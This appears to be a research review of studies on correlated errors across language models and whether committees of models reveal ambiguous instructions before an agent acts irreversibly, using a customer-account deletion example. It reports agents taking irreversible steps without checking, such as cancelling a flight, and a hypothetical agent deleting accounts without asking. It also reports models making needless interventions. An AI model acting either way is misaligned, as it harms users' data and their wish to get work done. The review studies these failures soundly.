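*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), which used language models to classify documents, reports a larger contrast. In one task, when at least one of two text-generating models misclassified a document, both did so 52% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. The overlap between text-generating models and RoBERTa, an older kind of model that doesn't generate text, was only 24%. But RoBERTa also relied more on the labelled examples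 for the task, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

Separately built models may converge partly as a mathematical consequence of improving. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) uses the formula from Krogh and Vedelsby to prove that independently trained models can come to agree without being accurate. Suppose two models each have a mean squared error within 0.01 of the best that any model of their type can achieve. If averaging their predictions also gives a model of that type, the average can improve on their mean error by at most 0.01. By the formula, this improvement equals a quarter of the mean squared difference between their predictions, so that difference is at most 0.04. This limit holds however large the best achievable error is. The argument applies only loosely to language models, because averaging two of them doesn't generally give a model of the same type.

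There is also evidence that models converge internally. *SharedSAE* (2026) looked for internal features common to four language models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Of 90 selected features, 88 corresponded to the same concept in all four. When the researchers artificially activated features, the words each model then favoured often overlapped. This is causal evidence about what the features do, but it doesn't show why separately trained models developed them.

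### Other explanations for shared errors

The way researchers run a test can make errors look related. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had individual models answer the same questions many times and checked whether groups of questions tended to be right or wrong together. Ali found no such groups in 12 runs with independent random draws, but found them in all three runs where the questions shared either a random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) or a set of worked examples in the prompt. Because the runs differed mainly in what the questions shared, this is good evidence that the sharing caused the groups. Members of an agent's committee could similarly make related errors if they all received a prompt whose examples used "old" to mean inactive.

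Models may also favour particular answer letters. Ali gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions four times, moving each answer to a different letter every time. Apart from differences in overall ability, the largest pattern in the errors followed the letters rather than the questions. This pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time with the original order. When a question counted as correct only if the model got it right all four times, the remaining pattern was weak and mostly involved two pairs of nearly identical models.

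Letter preference probably explains only a small part of the agreement Kim and colleagues found. To reach 60% agreement on Helm this way, two models would each have to put about three quarters of their wrong answers on the same letter. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine questions 1,200 times each, shuffling the answers and leaving out the paragraph needed to answer them. On three questions, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, so it must have been responding to the text of the answer. It often chose one answer far more than the others even when Bradley also removed the question. Models may therefore choose some wrong answers for reasons that have little to do with the question.

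Difficulty is another possible explanation, since two models are more likely to both be wrong on a hard question. Difficulty alone wouldn't make them choose the same wrong option, but a tempting option could. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth, and that more accurate models may be more likely to choose them. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was about the same at most levels of difficulty and only slightly higher on the hardest questions. But they measured difficulty by how many models answered correctly, which doesn't show how tempting the wrong options were. For an agent, a tempting misreading is as dangerous as one that comes from shared training data, because in both cases the models agree and the agent gets no signal to ask.

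Models sometimes agree on a "wrong" answer because the question or its answer key is flawed. Bradley compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 of them chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such cases exceptional. Across the whole test, even the least similar pair of models agreed on wrong answers at a rate about three standard deviations above chance.

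*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.83 on average, or 0.64 to 0.67 when the study limited the influence of extreme quantities. Errors were not clearly more correlated between models from the same family than between other models. Faulty reference answers explain little of this correlation too. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

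The same study compared repeated estimates from a single model. Their deviations from the model's average were almost uncorrelated, so taking more samples would cancel the random variation. But more samples would not change the model's average error on that question, and other models shared much of that error.

Models can also share an error because they answer a different question from the one the researchers score. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) tested language models as sources of initial estimates for statistical analyses. The errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and two recent Gemini models had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, based on only 34 estimates. Part of the correlation came from a mismatch between a variable's effect on its own and its effect when the other variables are held constant. If the models were estimating one kind of effect while the researchers scored the other, they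 had all interpreted the request in the same unintended way. Removing the mismatch lowered the correlations on real datasets with overlapping variables, but the correlations remained in a randomised test.

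## How much error can agreement hide?

How often two models agree on a wrong reading depends on how often each is wrong, as well as on how correlated their errors are. In a larger committee, it also depends on whether some instructions mislead every member at once.

### Two models

Gorbett and colleagues give an exact formula for the simplest case, in which two models judge whether the same claims are true. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The rate of false agreement is

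FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is how often both models would be wrong if their errors were independent. The second is the covariance of the errors, which is their correlation ρ times the product of their standard deviations. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Error correlation | Both models wrong | Share of one model's errors that disagreement exposes |
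|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |

When both models have the same error rate p, the exposed share is (1 − p)(1 − ρ). If the correlation ρ stays at 0.4, disagreement exposes at most 60% of mistakes, however accurate the models are.

Suppose "old" has only two readings, so two models that both misread it must agree on the same wrong reading. Deleting the accounts without asking required a chance of error below 0.1%. If the models' errors are independent, they will agree on the wrong reading 0.1% of the time when each misreads about 3.2% of instructions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, they will reach that level when each misreads only about 0.25%.

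Two models' error rates also set a maximum and a minimum for how often both accept the same false claim. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both can accept at most 5% of them, ten times the rate if their errors were independent. If each accepts 70% of false claims, both must accept at least 40% of them, however differently the models were built.

### What the measurements found

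Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, which covered topics such as simple facts, common misconceptions and the sentiment of film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models. The researchers read each verdict both from the model's probability of answering "yes" and from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations to tell true claims from false ones.

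The models' unadjusted answers produced false agreement on 30.2% of false claims, largely because the models said "yes" too readily. The researchers raised the threshold for a "yes" until each model accepted as many claims as its probe did. This cut false agreement to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the main type of probe. Nearly all of the remaining gap came from the probes' greater accuracy. Chance overlap accounted for 9.3 percentage points of false agreement among the adjusted answers and 5.4 among the probes, while correlation accounted for 4.0 and 3.7.

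Two probes disagreed on 43% of the more accurate one's errors, or 39% with a second type of probe, which left more than half of those errors hidden. The rate of false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across combinations, so an average from one study is a poor guide to the pair an agent would use.

The 30.2% figure also matters for how an agent should consult its committee. If it asks each member whether "old" means unused for a year, they may all say "yes" because they tend to accept whatever they are shown. Asking each member what "old" means would avoid this. The rates may be lower for models that can reason before answering, since Gorbett and colleagues collected one-word verdicts and switched reasoning off in the six models that had it.

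### The effective number of votes

For a larger committee, the same loss of information can be expressed as a number of votes. Suppose k votes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. Their average has variance (σ²/k)(1 + (k − 1)ρ), while the average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

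The first five judges were worth 1.96 votes on average, and the other four added only 0.22. If the correlation stays the same as the committee grows, its worth approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, or about 2.6 votes. The committee was still worth between 1.9 and 2.5 votes when Kohli changed the prompt, the sampling temperature or the task.

A panel with less correlated errors is equivalent to more independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight models judging responses were worth 3.51 independent judges. Ignoring the correlation could change a conclusion. In one example, the panel cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of responses. Treating all the votes as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance, but treating each pair as a single observation gave 1.52.

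### What unanimity is worth

If nine independent votes are unanimous, the formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n) puts an upper limit of 28% on the chance of another reading. Using the effective number of votes, 2.18, instead of nine raises the limit to about 75%, and using the maximum of 2.6 raises it to about 69%. These higher limits are only illustrative, because the effective number describes how much an average of votes varies, which doesn't determine how often all the votes will match.

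The same substitution changes the result for the company where only 1% of deletion requests have a second reading. The chance that the user meant something else despite a unanimous vote rises from about 0.01% to about 0.14%. That is above the 0.1% limit, so the agent should ask.

In Kohli's study, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right on about 99.98% of the items they agreed on. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the full set, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli allowed for shared difficulty by grouping items according to how much the annotators disagreed, and found that it accounted for less than 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

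These counts make it possible to compare three rules for an agent. If an agent's instructions were as hard as Kohli's 1,000 items and users always answered correctly, the earlier costs of 2 minutes for a question, 20 for a wrong archiving and 2,000 for a wrong deletion would give these results:

| Rule | Questions | Wrong actions | Minutes lost when archiving | Minutes lost when deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
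| Follow the majority | 0 | 280 | 5,600 | 560,000 |
| Ask if anyone dissents | 681 | 29 | 1,942 | 59,362 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Asking on any dissent catches 251 of the majority's 280 errors, far more than one might expect from the figure of 2.18 votes. For archiving, this policy has a slightly lower total loss than asking every time. For deletion, its loss is about 30 times as high, because the 29 unanimous errors outweigh all the questions avoided. Ordinary instructions are probably clearer than these items, many of which divided the human annotators too. But the error rate among unanimous verdicts would have to fall from 9.1% to 0.1% before the agent could delete anything without asking.

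*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows a similar difference between following the majority and asking when models disagree. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. An agent that asked whenever any model disagreed would have missed an error on at most 1.6% of questions, although the study doesn't report how often it would have had to ask.

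The best voting rule also depends on when errors are correlated. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. In this model, correlations can differ between cases the committee should approve and cases it should reject. These correlations are then used to set the number of approvals required when wrong approvals and wrong rejections are not equally harmful. For an agent that deletes accounts, the correlation on misleading instructions matters most, and a low average across all instructions could hide a high correlation on those.

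### Why pairs can't show when everyone fails

The effective number of votes depends only on how the errors of each pair of committee members are related. An agent that asks whenever any member disagrees also needs to know how often all the members fail together, which can't be determined from pairwise figures.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a proof that uses only three models. Here it is as two committees, A, B and C, each facing four equally likely kinds of question:

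| Kind of question | Wrong in the first committee | Wrong in the second committee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both committees, each model is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time. Independent errors would produce the same rates, so every pairwise correlation is zero and the formula counts three full votes for each committee. But the three models in the first committee are never all wrong on the same question, while those in the second are all wrong on a quarter of the questions.

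Chen then measured how often this happens, using 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Chen also predicted this rate from how often pairs of models failed together, assuming that each model's success depends on a hidden score with a bell-shaped distribution and choosing the correlations between scores to match the pairwise failures. The predicted rate was 2.1%, or 2.3% when every pair had its own correlation. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the first prediction, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4, which is wide because it is based on 17 problems. The gap was zero for two models and grew with the size of the group.

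Chen's explanation is that some problems mislead every model. Suppose 5% of instructions do this, and each model independently makes errors on 10% of the rest. Two models are then both wrong on 5.95% of all instructions, while committees of nine and of a thousand are each unanimously wrong on about 5.0%. Adding members beyond the first few therefore gives almost no further protection.

The rate for current systems is probably lower on this test, because Chen left out dedicated reasoning models and the best model in the group solved only 83.6% of the problems. The rate also depends on a test's format. On 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%. Part of the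 increase may come from using fewer models, but average accuracy also fell from 66% to 51% when Chen compared the same models on the same questions in both formats.

When dozens of models choose among four options, at least one is likely to pick the right answer by luck. Lucky guesses are unlikely when committee members write their own interpretations of an instruction, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often all the members are wrong.

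### Wrong in different ways

Chen counts a failure whenever every model is wrong, even if their answers differ. An agent that asks when the committee disagrees would still ask in that case. For example, the user might mean the closed accounts, while one member chooses the unused accounts and another chooses those from the previous system. Both members would be wrong, but the agent would ask instead of deleting anything.

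Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, treat the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer as the rate at which both are wrong multiplied by the chance that their wrong answers match. The two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.4, are both wrong 4.6% of the time. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, as Kim and colleagues found on one of their leaderboards, they give the same wrong answer in 2.8% of cases, and the agent gets no warning. Disagreement then exposes 72% of one model's errors, compared with 54% if their wrong answers always matched.

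How much this helps depends on how many wrong answers are available and how tempting they are:

- In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, the four models answered "yes" or "no", so whenever all of them were wrong, they also agreed. This happened on 172 of 3,000 items.
- Kohli's judges had two wrong answers to choose from. Of the 51 items on which all nine were wrong, they were unanimous on 29 and split on the other 22.
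- *FinExam-10K* (2026) tested 17 models on multiple-choice questions from professional finance exams. All of them failed on 188 questions, but they all chose the same wrong option on only 41 of those, or 22%.

The finance result is more encouraging for a large committee than for a small one. On the typical question that all 17 models failed, about 81% of the models chose the same wrong option, so three models drawn at random would all choose it about half the time. Three quarters of the 188 questions lacked some of their context, so some of the disagreement may reflect guesswork.

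When every committee member is wrong in a different way, and the agent offers the user only the committee's readings, all the options will be wrong and a hurried user may pick the closest. The agent's question should leave room for an answer that no member suggested.

### Asking one model many times

Sampling one model repeatedly shows how strongly it prefers a reading, but not whether that reading is right. If a model has a 95% chance of choosing a wrong reading in each sample, nine independent samples will all choose it 63% of the time. At 99%, they will all choose it 91% of the time.

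*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examines how often a model agrees with itself and is wrong. It analyses 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1, asking each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, the full-sized model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The full-sized model was more consistent than mini but no more accurate.

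The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, so the 48% figure is less precise than it looks. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions, and GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more often at the same accuracy. Some of the supposed errors come from faulty answer keys, and others from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of the questions.

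Shuffling the answer options can filter out that kind of false consistency, but *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that many errors remain. The study presented each question with its options in eight different orders. When a general language model chose the same answer all eight times, that answer was still wrong in 18% to 22% of cases, depending on the model.

Ding also ran a smaller check on Claude models newer than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, with ten samples for each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent, but it was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement answers. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because Opus 4.7 got only 58% of the questions right, while the best model in one of Chen's comparisons got 91% on multiple-choice questions from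 the same test.

Comparing different models didn't reliably expose these errors either. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as Ding expected by chance.

Ding's main study didn't include models trained to reason at length before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning by testing two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without it using the same weights. Althoubi sampled each model eight times per question on five tests. With reasoning, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. But two wrong answers to the same question became more likely to match for both models on all five tests. For the larger model on GPQA Diamond, the chance of a match rose from 61%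 to 74%.

A reasoning model would therefore misread fewer instructions, but repeated sampling would be less likely to reveal each misreading. Kohli found a related effect across different models. When the nine judges reasoned step by step, their average error correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456, the panel's effective number of votes fell to 1.94, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 69%.

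## Do committees notice the ambiguities that matter?

Most studies of shared errors use questions with an answer key, such as maths problems, where the correct answer is the same for everyone who asks. The instruction "Delete the old customer accounts" has no such key, because two users can type the same words and mean different accounts. The correct reading is what the user meant, which may depend on facts that no model has seen.

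High error correlations on exam questions therefore don't show how a committee would handle an ambiguous instruction. Models that give the same wrong answers to hard questions might still interpret "old" differently, and the agent would then ask. But a committee might also agree on one meaning, even if its models rarely make mistakes, and the agent would then proceed without asking a user who meant something else.

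### One instruction, three outcomes

Suppose nine committee members interpret the instruction, and five choose the 3,000 unused accounts while four choose the 400 closed ones. Asking the user which accounts they meant is useful whichever reading has more votes, because the two plans differ by at least 2,600 customers and the answer decides whether those customers keep their records.

Suppose all nine committee members take "old" to mean closed, but five find the closed accounts by a status column and four by a closing date. Both methods select the same 400 rows. An agent that compared the commands instead of the rows would ask a needless question about a column the user may not know about.

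Finally, suppose all nine take "old" to mean unused for a year. This company moved to a new system two years ago, and its staff have called the leftover accounts "the old accounts" ever since. The user meant those 1,100. The agent deletes 3,000 accounts without asking, and the user wanted to keep at least 1,900 of them. This is a missed ambiguity, and the votes are the same as they would be for a clear instruction.

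### Why nobody dissents

One possible reason the committee didn't flag the ambiguity is that its members lacked private context. The staff's use of "old" is a habit of speech in one office. If nobody wrote it down, no training data could contain it, so even models with completely unrelated training would miss it.

Another possible cause is that the models share a default reading because they learned from similar text. A person looking at the same database might well think of the previous system.

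In principle, one could tell the two explanations apart by giving the instruction and the database to 100 careful people who know nothing else about the company. If nearly all of them choose the unused accounts, the models lacked a private fact. If 30 people choose the previous-system accounts and no model does, the models share a default that people don't.

An agent can avoid the mistake even when the right meaning depends on private context. Training can't supply the meaning this company uses, but it can supply the fact that companies differ. A model can then list the previous system as a possibility, which is enough for the agent to ask. The agent may also be able to find the missing fact itself. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistant agents, builds its tasks around "hidden intents", which are requirements that the user's request leaves out but that the agent can infer from earlier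 sessions or saved files, or discover by asking.

In other cases, only the user knows the missing detail. *AmbiBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, gives the example of a user who wants a meal with a Coke Zero without ice. If the instruction doesn't mention ice, a committee would probably agree on an order that is slightly wrong.

### When models split into camps

The clearest evidence that models can split over a real ambiguity comes from a finance study. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. One question, "Did daily trading volume change over time?", left unclear whether volume meant the number of shares or their value in dollars.

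Ninety agents measured dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Both answers are correct, because the fund's price roughly doubled over the period. Agents within each group almost agreed: the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.25 percentage points for dollars and 0.11 for shares. Whether an agent measured dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation in the answers.

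Nine agents drawn at random from the 150 would all choose the same meaning only about 1% of the time. But the result depends heavily on which models are on the committee. A follow-up, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), gave the same task to 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models, and 34 of them counted shares. The last column below assumes nine agents choose independently at the observed rates.

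| Model | Dollar volume | Share volume | Chance that nine agents agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 20% | 13% |
| Codex models | 3% | 97% | 77% |

A Codex committee would usually miss an ambiguity that a Sonnet committee would almost always reveal by disagreeing. A committee with three agents of each kind would agree about 0.1% of the time, because Opus and Codex have opposite defaults. This supports mixing developers, though the evidence comes from a single question. Models from one developer can differ just as sharply. When Gao and Xiao asked whether the market had become more efficient, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one standard measure, and all 50 Opus agents used another.

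The same experiment also produced a disagreement that the agents did not need to ask the user about. They had to say whether the gap between the best buying and selling prices had changed. Some fitted a trend to the gap itself and others to its logarithm, but all 150 found that it had shrunk, at similar rates. A user who wants to know whether trading became cheaper does not need to choose between the two methods.

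A choice that looked just as technical reversed the answer about market efficiency. Among agents using the measure that most Sonnet agents preferred, those that ignored its sign typically found a rise of 1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign found a fall of 0.6%. An agent can't tell from the description of a choice whether it will change the answer, so it has to compare the results.

Disagreement can also disappear while the ambiguity remains. The agents later saw the five highest-rated reports and could revise their own. Four of those reports used the same measure of how far trades move prices, and the share of agents using it rose from 56% to 99%. The question was still vague, but the agents had copied an interpretation of it from the examples. If an agent's committee members can read one another's interpretations before they vote, they may lose useful disagreement in the same way.

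### Sorting ambiguous requests from clear ones

A useful committee must also agree when a request is clear. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) used disagreement to label queries as ambiguous or clear, in order to train a single model to ask questions. Five models from different developers answer each query. The system groups the answers by meaning, calculates the entropy of the groups using natural logarithms, and labels the query ambiguous if the entropy is at least 0.45. One dissenter among five gives an entropy of 0.50, so any dissent is enough.

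Yang and colleagues compared the share of queries flagged with the share that needed clarification according to three existing tests:

| Test | Needs clarification | Flagged by five models | Flagged by sampling one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 61.9% | 77.8% | 53.9% |
| IN3 | 88.0% | 73.2% | 34.3% |
| CLAMBER | 50.0% | 61.1% | 31.0% |

These totals let us calculate the minimum number of errors the committee made, but not whether it flagged the right queries. On IN3, a set of vague requests for help with tasks, the percentages mean that 95 of the 108 requests needed clarification. The five models flagged 79, so they missed at least 16. Repeated samples from one model flagged 37 and missed at least 58. The five models must also have flagged at least 42% of the clear queries on ClariLM-test and at least 22% on CLAMBER.

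Yang and colleagues tentatively explain why repeated sampling is weak. When a query strongly suggests one answer to a model, the model's samples may stay similar even at a higher temperature, a setting that makes outputs more varied. The five models exposed different interpretations more often than repeated sampling did. The explanation fits the trading results, where Codex agents nearly always made the same choice.

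Disagreement was not reliable enough to use alone. CLAIM also uses a reasoning model to judge whether each query is complete, and another model settles any conflict between the two signals. They conflicted on 47% of the queries in ClariLM-test. Both signals are yes-or-no, so one is wrong in every conflict, and at least one of them must have an error rate of 23% or more.

The full procedure classified 60% of CLAMBER correctly, where guessing would give 50%. On IN3 it reached 85%, slightly below the 88% that always asking would score. The queries may be part of the difficulty, because five models that receive "Recommend some coffee shops" can name different shops while understanding the request in the same way.

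### Readings that people see and models miss

To find out whether models share default interpretations that people don't, researchers need many human interpretations of the same text. Kohli's nine models judged pairs of sentences that 100 people had also labelled, so the data include the full spread of human answers as well as the majority answer. The models tended to disagree more on pairs that divided people more, but the rank correlation was only 0.30. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups ranked the pairs identically from least to most divisive.

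Kohli also measured what share of the models' votes would have to change to match the human distribution. It was 19% for the third of items on which people disagreed least and 35% for the third on which they disagreed most. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because nine votes can't exactly reproduce the proportions of 100 votes. Nine people chosen at random would differ from the full group by 9% on average if the group were split 90/8/2, and by 17% if it were split 50/40/10. The models' mismatch was roughly twice as large as in these examples.

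At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items, but the nine models were unanimous on 319. So on at least 140 items, the models all gave the same answer even though more than a fifth of the annotators had chosen a different one. Nine randomly chosen annotators would be unanimous on at most 13% of the other 821 items, or about 110. The true gap is probably larger than 30 items, because 140 is the lowest possible figure for the models and 110 is the highest for people.

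If users were similarly divided over the meaning of a deletion request, a unanimous committee would have more than a 20% chance of misreading it, while the rule for permanent deletions allows at most 0.1%.

The models' mistakes were mostly interpretations that many people shared, as a plausible misreading of "old" would be. On the 51 items where all nine models differed from the human majority, an average of 35% of the annotators agreed with the panel's answer. On 22 of those items, no answer had the support of half the annotators. Some of the human disagreement may reflect carelessness or confusion about the labels, however, so it isn't a pure measure of ambiguity.

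An agent's committee has to interpret instructions in its own words, and some evidence suggests that models are also too uniform at open-ended tasks. According to Kohli, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found strikingly similar outputs on such tasks, both across repeated samples from one model and across model families. It also found that models were poorly calibrated as judges on items where human annotators disagree.

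In the trading experiment, all 150 Claude agents estimated change by fitting a straight-line trend over time. None used relative changes from one period to the next, as 58% of 164 human research teams had in an earlier study. Gao and Xiao caution that the human teams had different data and mostly different questions, and that their instructions to the agents may have encouraged fitting a trend. Even so, a committee of all 150 agents would not have revealed that most human teams in a similar position used a different method.

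More capable models may not solve this problem. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested 20 agents on building financial spreadsheets. On one question, seven reported a company's balance of share capital, 933.6 million, instead of the change in cash flow, 26.4 million. The question had a definite answer, so this was a shared misreading rather than an ambiguity. Among the 12 agents based on Claude and GPT models, misreadings and poor professional judgement accounted for 85% of the faulty attempts, compared with 52% for the other eight. The stronger agents made far fewer errors in building the spreadsheets, but they didn't misread less often.

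### Vague words and similar objects

An instruction can be ambiguous because its words are vague or because several things fit them. "Delete the Hamburg account" is ambiguous in the second way if the database contains two Hamburg accounts. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied both problems in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using a puzzle in which a human describes a piece and an AI model has to pick it out of 24. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 to state how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and calculated the entropy of those probabilities.

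As the instructions went from overspecified to vague, the error rate rose from 0% to 77% and the entropy rose from 1.9 to 4.0 bits, compared with 4.6 bits for a blind guess among 24 pieces. The models' stated uncertainty therefore followed the vagueness of the instructions quite well.

When the researchers replaced distinct alternative pieces with look-alikes, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but entropy rose only about a fifth as much as it did for vague wording. The models often moved their probability to a wrong look-alike instead of spreading it over the look-alikes. With images of the pieces, the models' top choice changed on 38% of turns, and 79% of those changes were to a look-alike. The models were almost as confident in the new choice as in the old one.

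This entropy comes from one model's stated probabilities, so it doesn't directly show how a committee would vote. The votes could reveal an ambiguity that was missing from every model's stated probabilities, but only if different models chose different look-alikes.

### Noticing without asking

Su and Cardie found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to classify it, but otherwise almost always answer it directly. Comparing a committee's answers therefore doesn't reveal whether its members can recognise the ambiguity. All nine members might be able to explain that "old" has several meanings and still delete the unused accounts, because each acts on the reading it finds most likely.

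The kinds of ambiguity that models recognise also differ from those that people name. Su and Cardie categorised the explanations for questions that models had correctly classified as ambiguous. Compared with people's explanations, the models' cited names shared by several people or things too often and scope too rarely. An example of scope ambiguity is "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be answered with a continent, a front or a single battle. "Old customer accounts" is partly a question of scope, because it doesn't specify how much of the database the user wants to remove.

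Similarly, the models in the puzzle study held back more often as their stated uncertainty grew, but they rarely asked questions. With images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 asked about twice as often on turns where the AI player in the original recordings had chosen the wrong piece, though this pattern disappeared when it received the pieces as text.

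A fixed threshold on the stated uncertainty would not have worked well either. Flagging every turn above the median would have caught 57–68% of the wrong choices, but also 41–48% of the correct ones.

If the model doesn't ask, the user may not notice the mistake. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recordings of the puzzle in which the AI player often just repeated the human's description. When participants couldn't see the board, they accepted 78% of the wrong choices and 79% of the correct ones, so they couldn't tell them apart. Adding a precise description of the chosen piece cut acceptance of wrong choices to 57% and hardly affected acceptance of correct ones. An agent that announces "I will delete the old accounts" likewise repeats the user's message without showing which accounts it has chosen.

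Earlier work suggests that human behaviour is a poor standard for when to ask. In *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, Testoni and Fernández (2024) used recordings of a game in which one person describes a picture and another redraws it from clip art. They trained a small model to do the drawing and tested whether its uncertainty predicted when people had asked for clarification. The prediction was only slightly better than random guessing, scoring 0.188 against 0.142 for average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts the right cases first. Measuring uncertainty with an ensemble of models did not improve the prediction.

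But people were inconsistent about when they asked. Of 2,274 opening instructions that mentioned an object without giving its size, only about 6% led to a question about size. A wrong guess does little harm in a drawing game, so many players probably guessed. A model that asked when its own uncertainty was high reproduced the pictures better than one that learned from people when to ask. The weak match between uncertainty and human questions is therefore not strong evidence against using uncertainty to decide when to ask.

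### When the possibilities are known

The balance of errors changes when a model doesn't have to generate the alternatives itself. Each prompt in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* leaves one preference or objective open, or contains constraints that may be impossible to satisfy together. Half of the 4,320 tasks need no intervention.

When shown the alternatives, GPT-6 Astra and Claude-5-Sonnet both made far more needless interventions than they missed necessary ones. GPT-6 Astra made the wrong decision on 303 (14%) of the 2,160 tasks where it should simply have acted, and on 18 (0.8%) of the 2,160 that called for a question or a changed constraint. For Claude-5-Sonnet, the figures were 22% and 4%.

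Some of the needless interventions came from the way the prompt described the required answer. Li and colleagues tested the models on a separate set of paired tasks, where the model should act in one task of each pair and intervene in the other. When the prompt spelled out the required response, GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the pairs entirely right, up from 77%. Needless questions therefore look fairly easy to reduce. Missed ambiguities are probably harder to reduce, because an agent interpreting "old" has no list of possible meanings and must first think of the one the user had in mind.

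### A test that seems to be missing

The most direct evidence would come from a test that gave a committee instructions for irreversible actions and recorded in advance what each user meant. A limited search found no such test, although several come close.

*AgentAbstain* contains 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair, while a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask. Ambiguous actions are one of its eight categories. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents noticed the problem only after taking the irreversible step, such as cancelling a flight before discovering that no suitable replacement existed. But *AgentAbstain* scores each agent individually, so it doesn't show whether several models would have shared a misreading.

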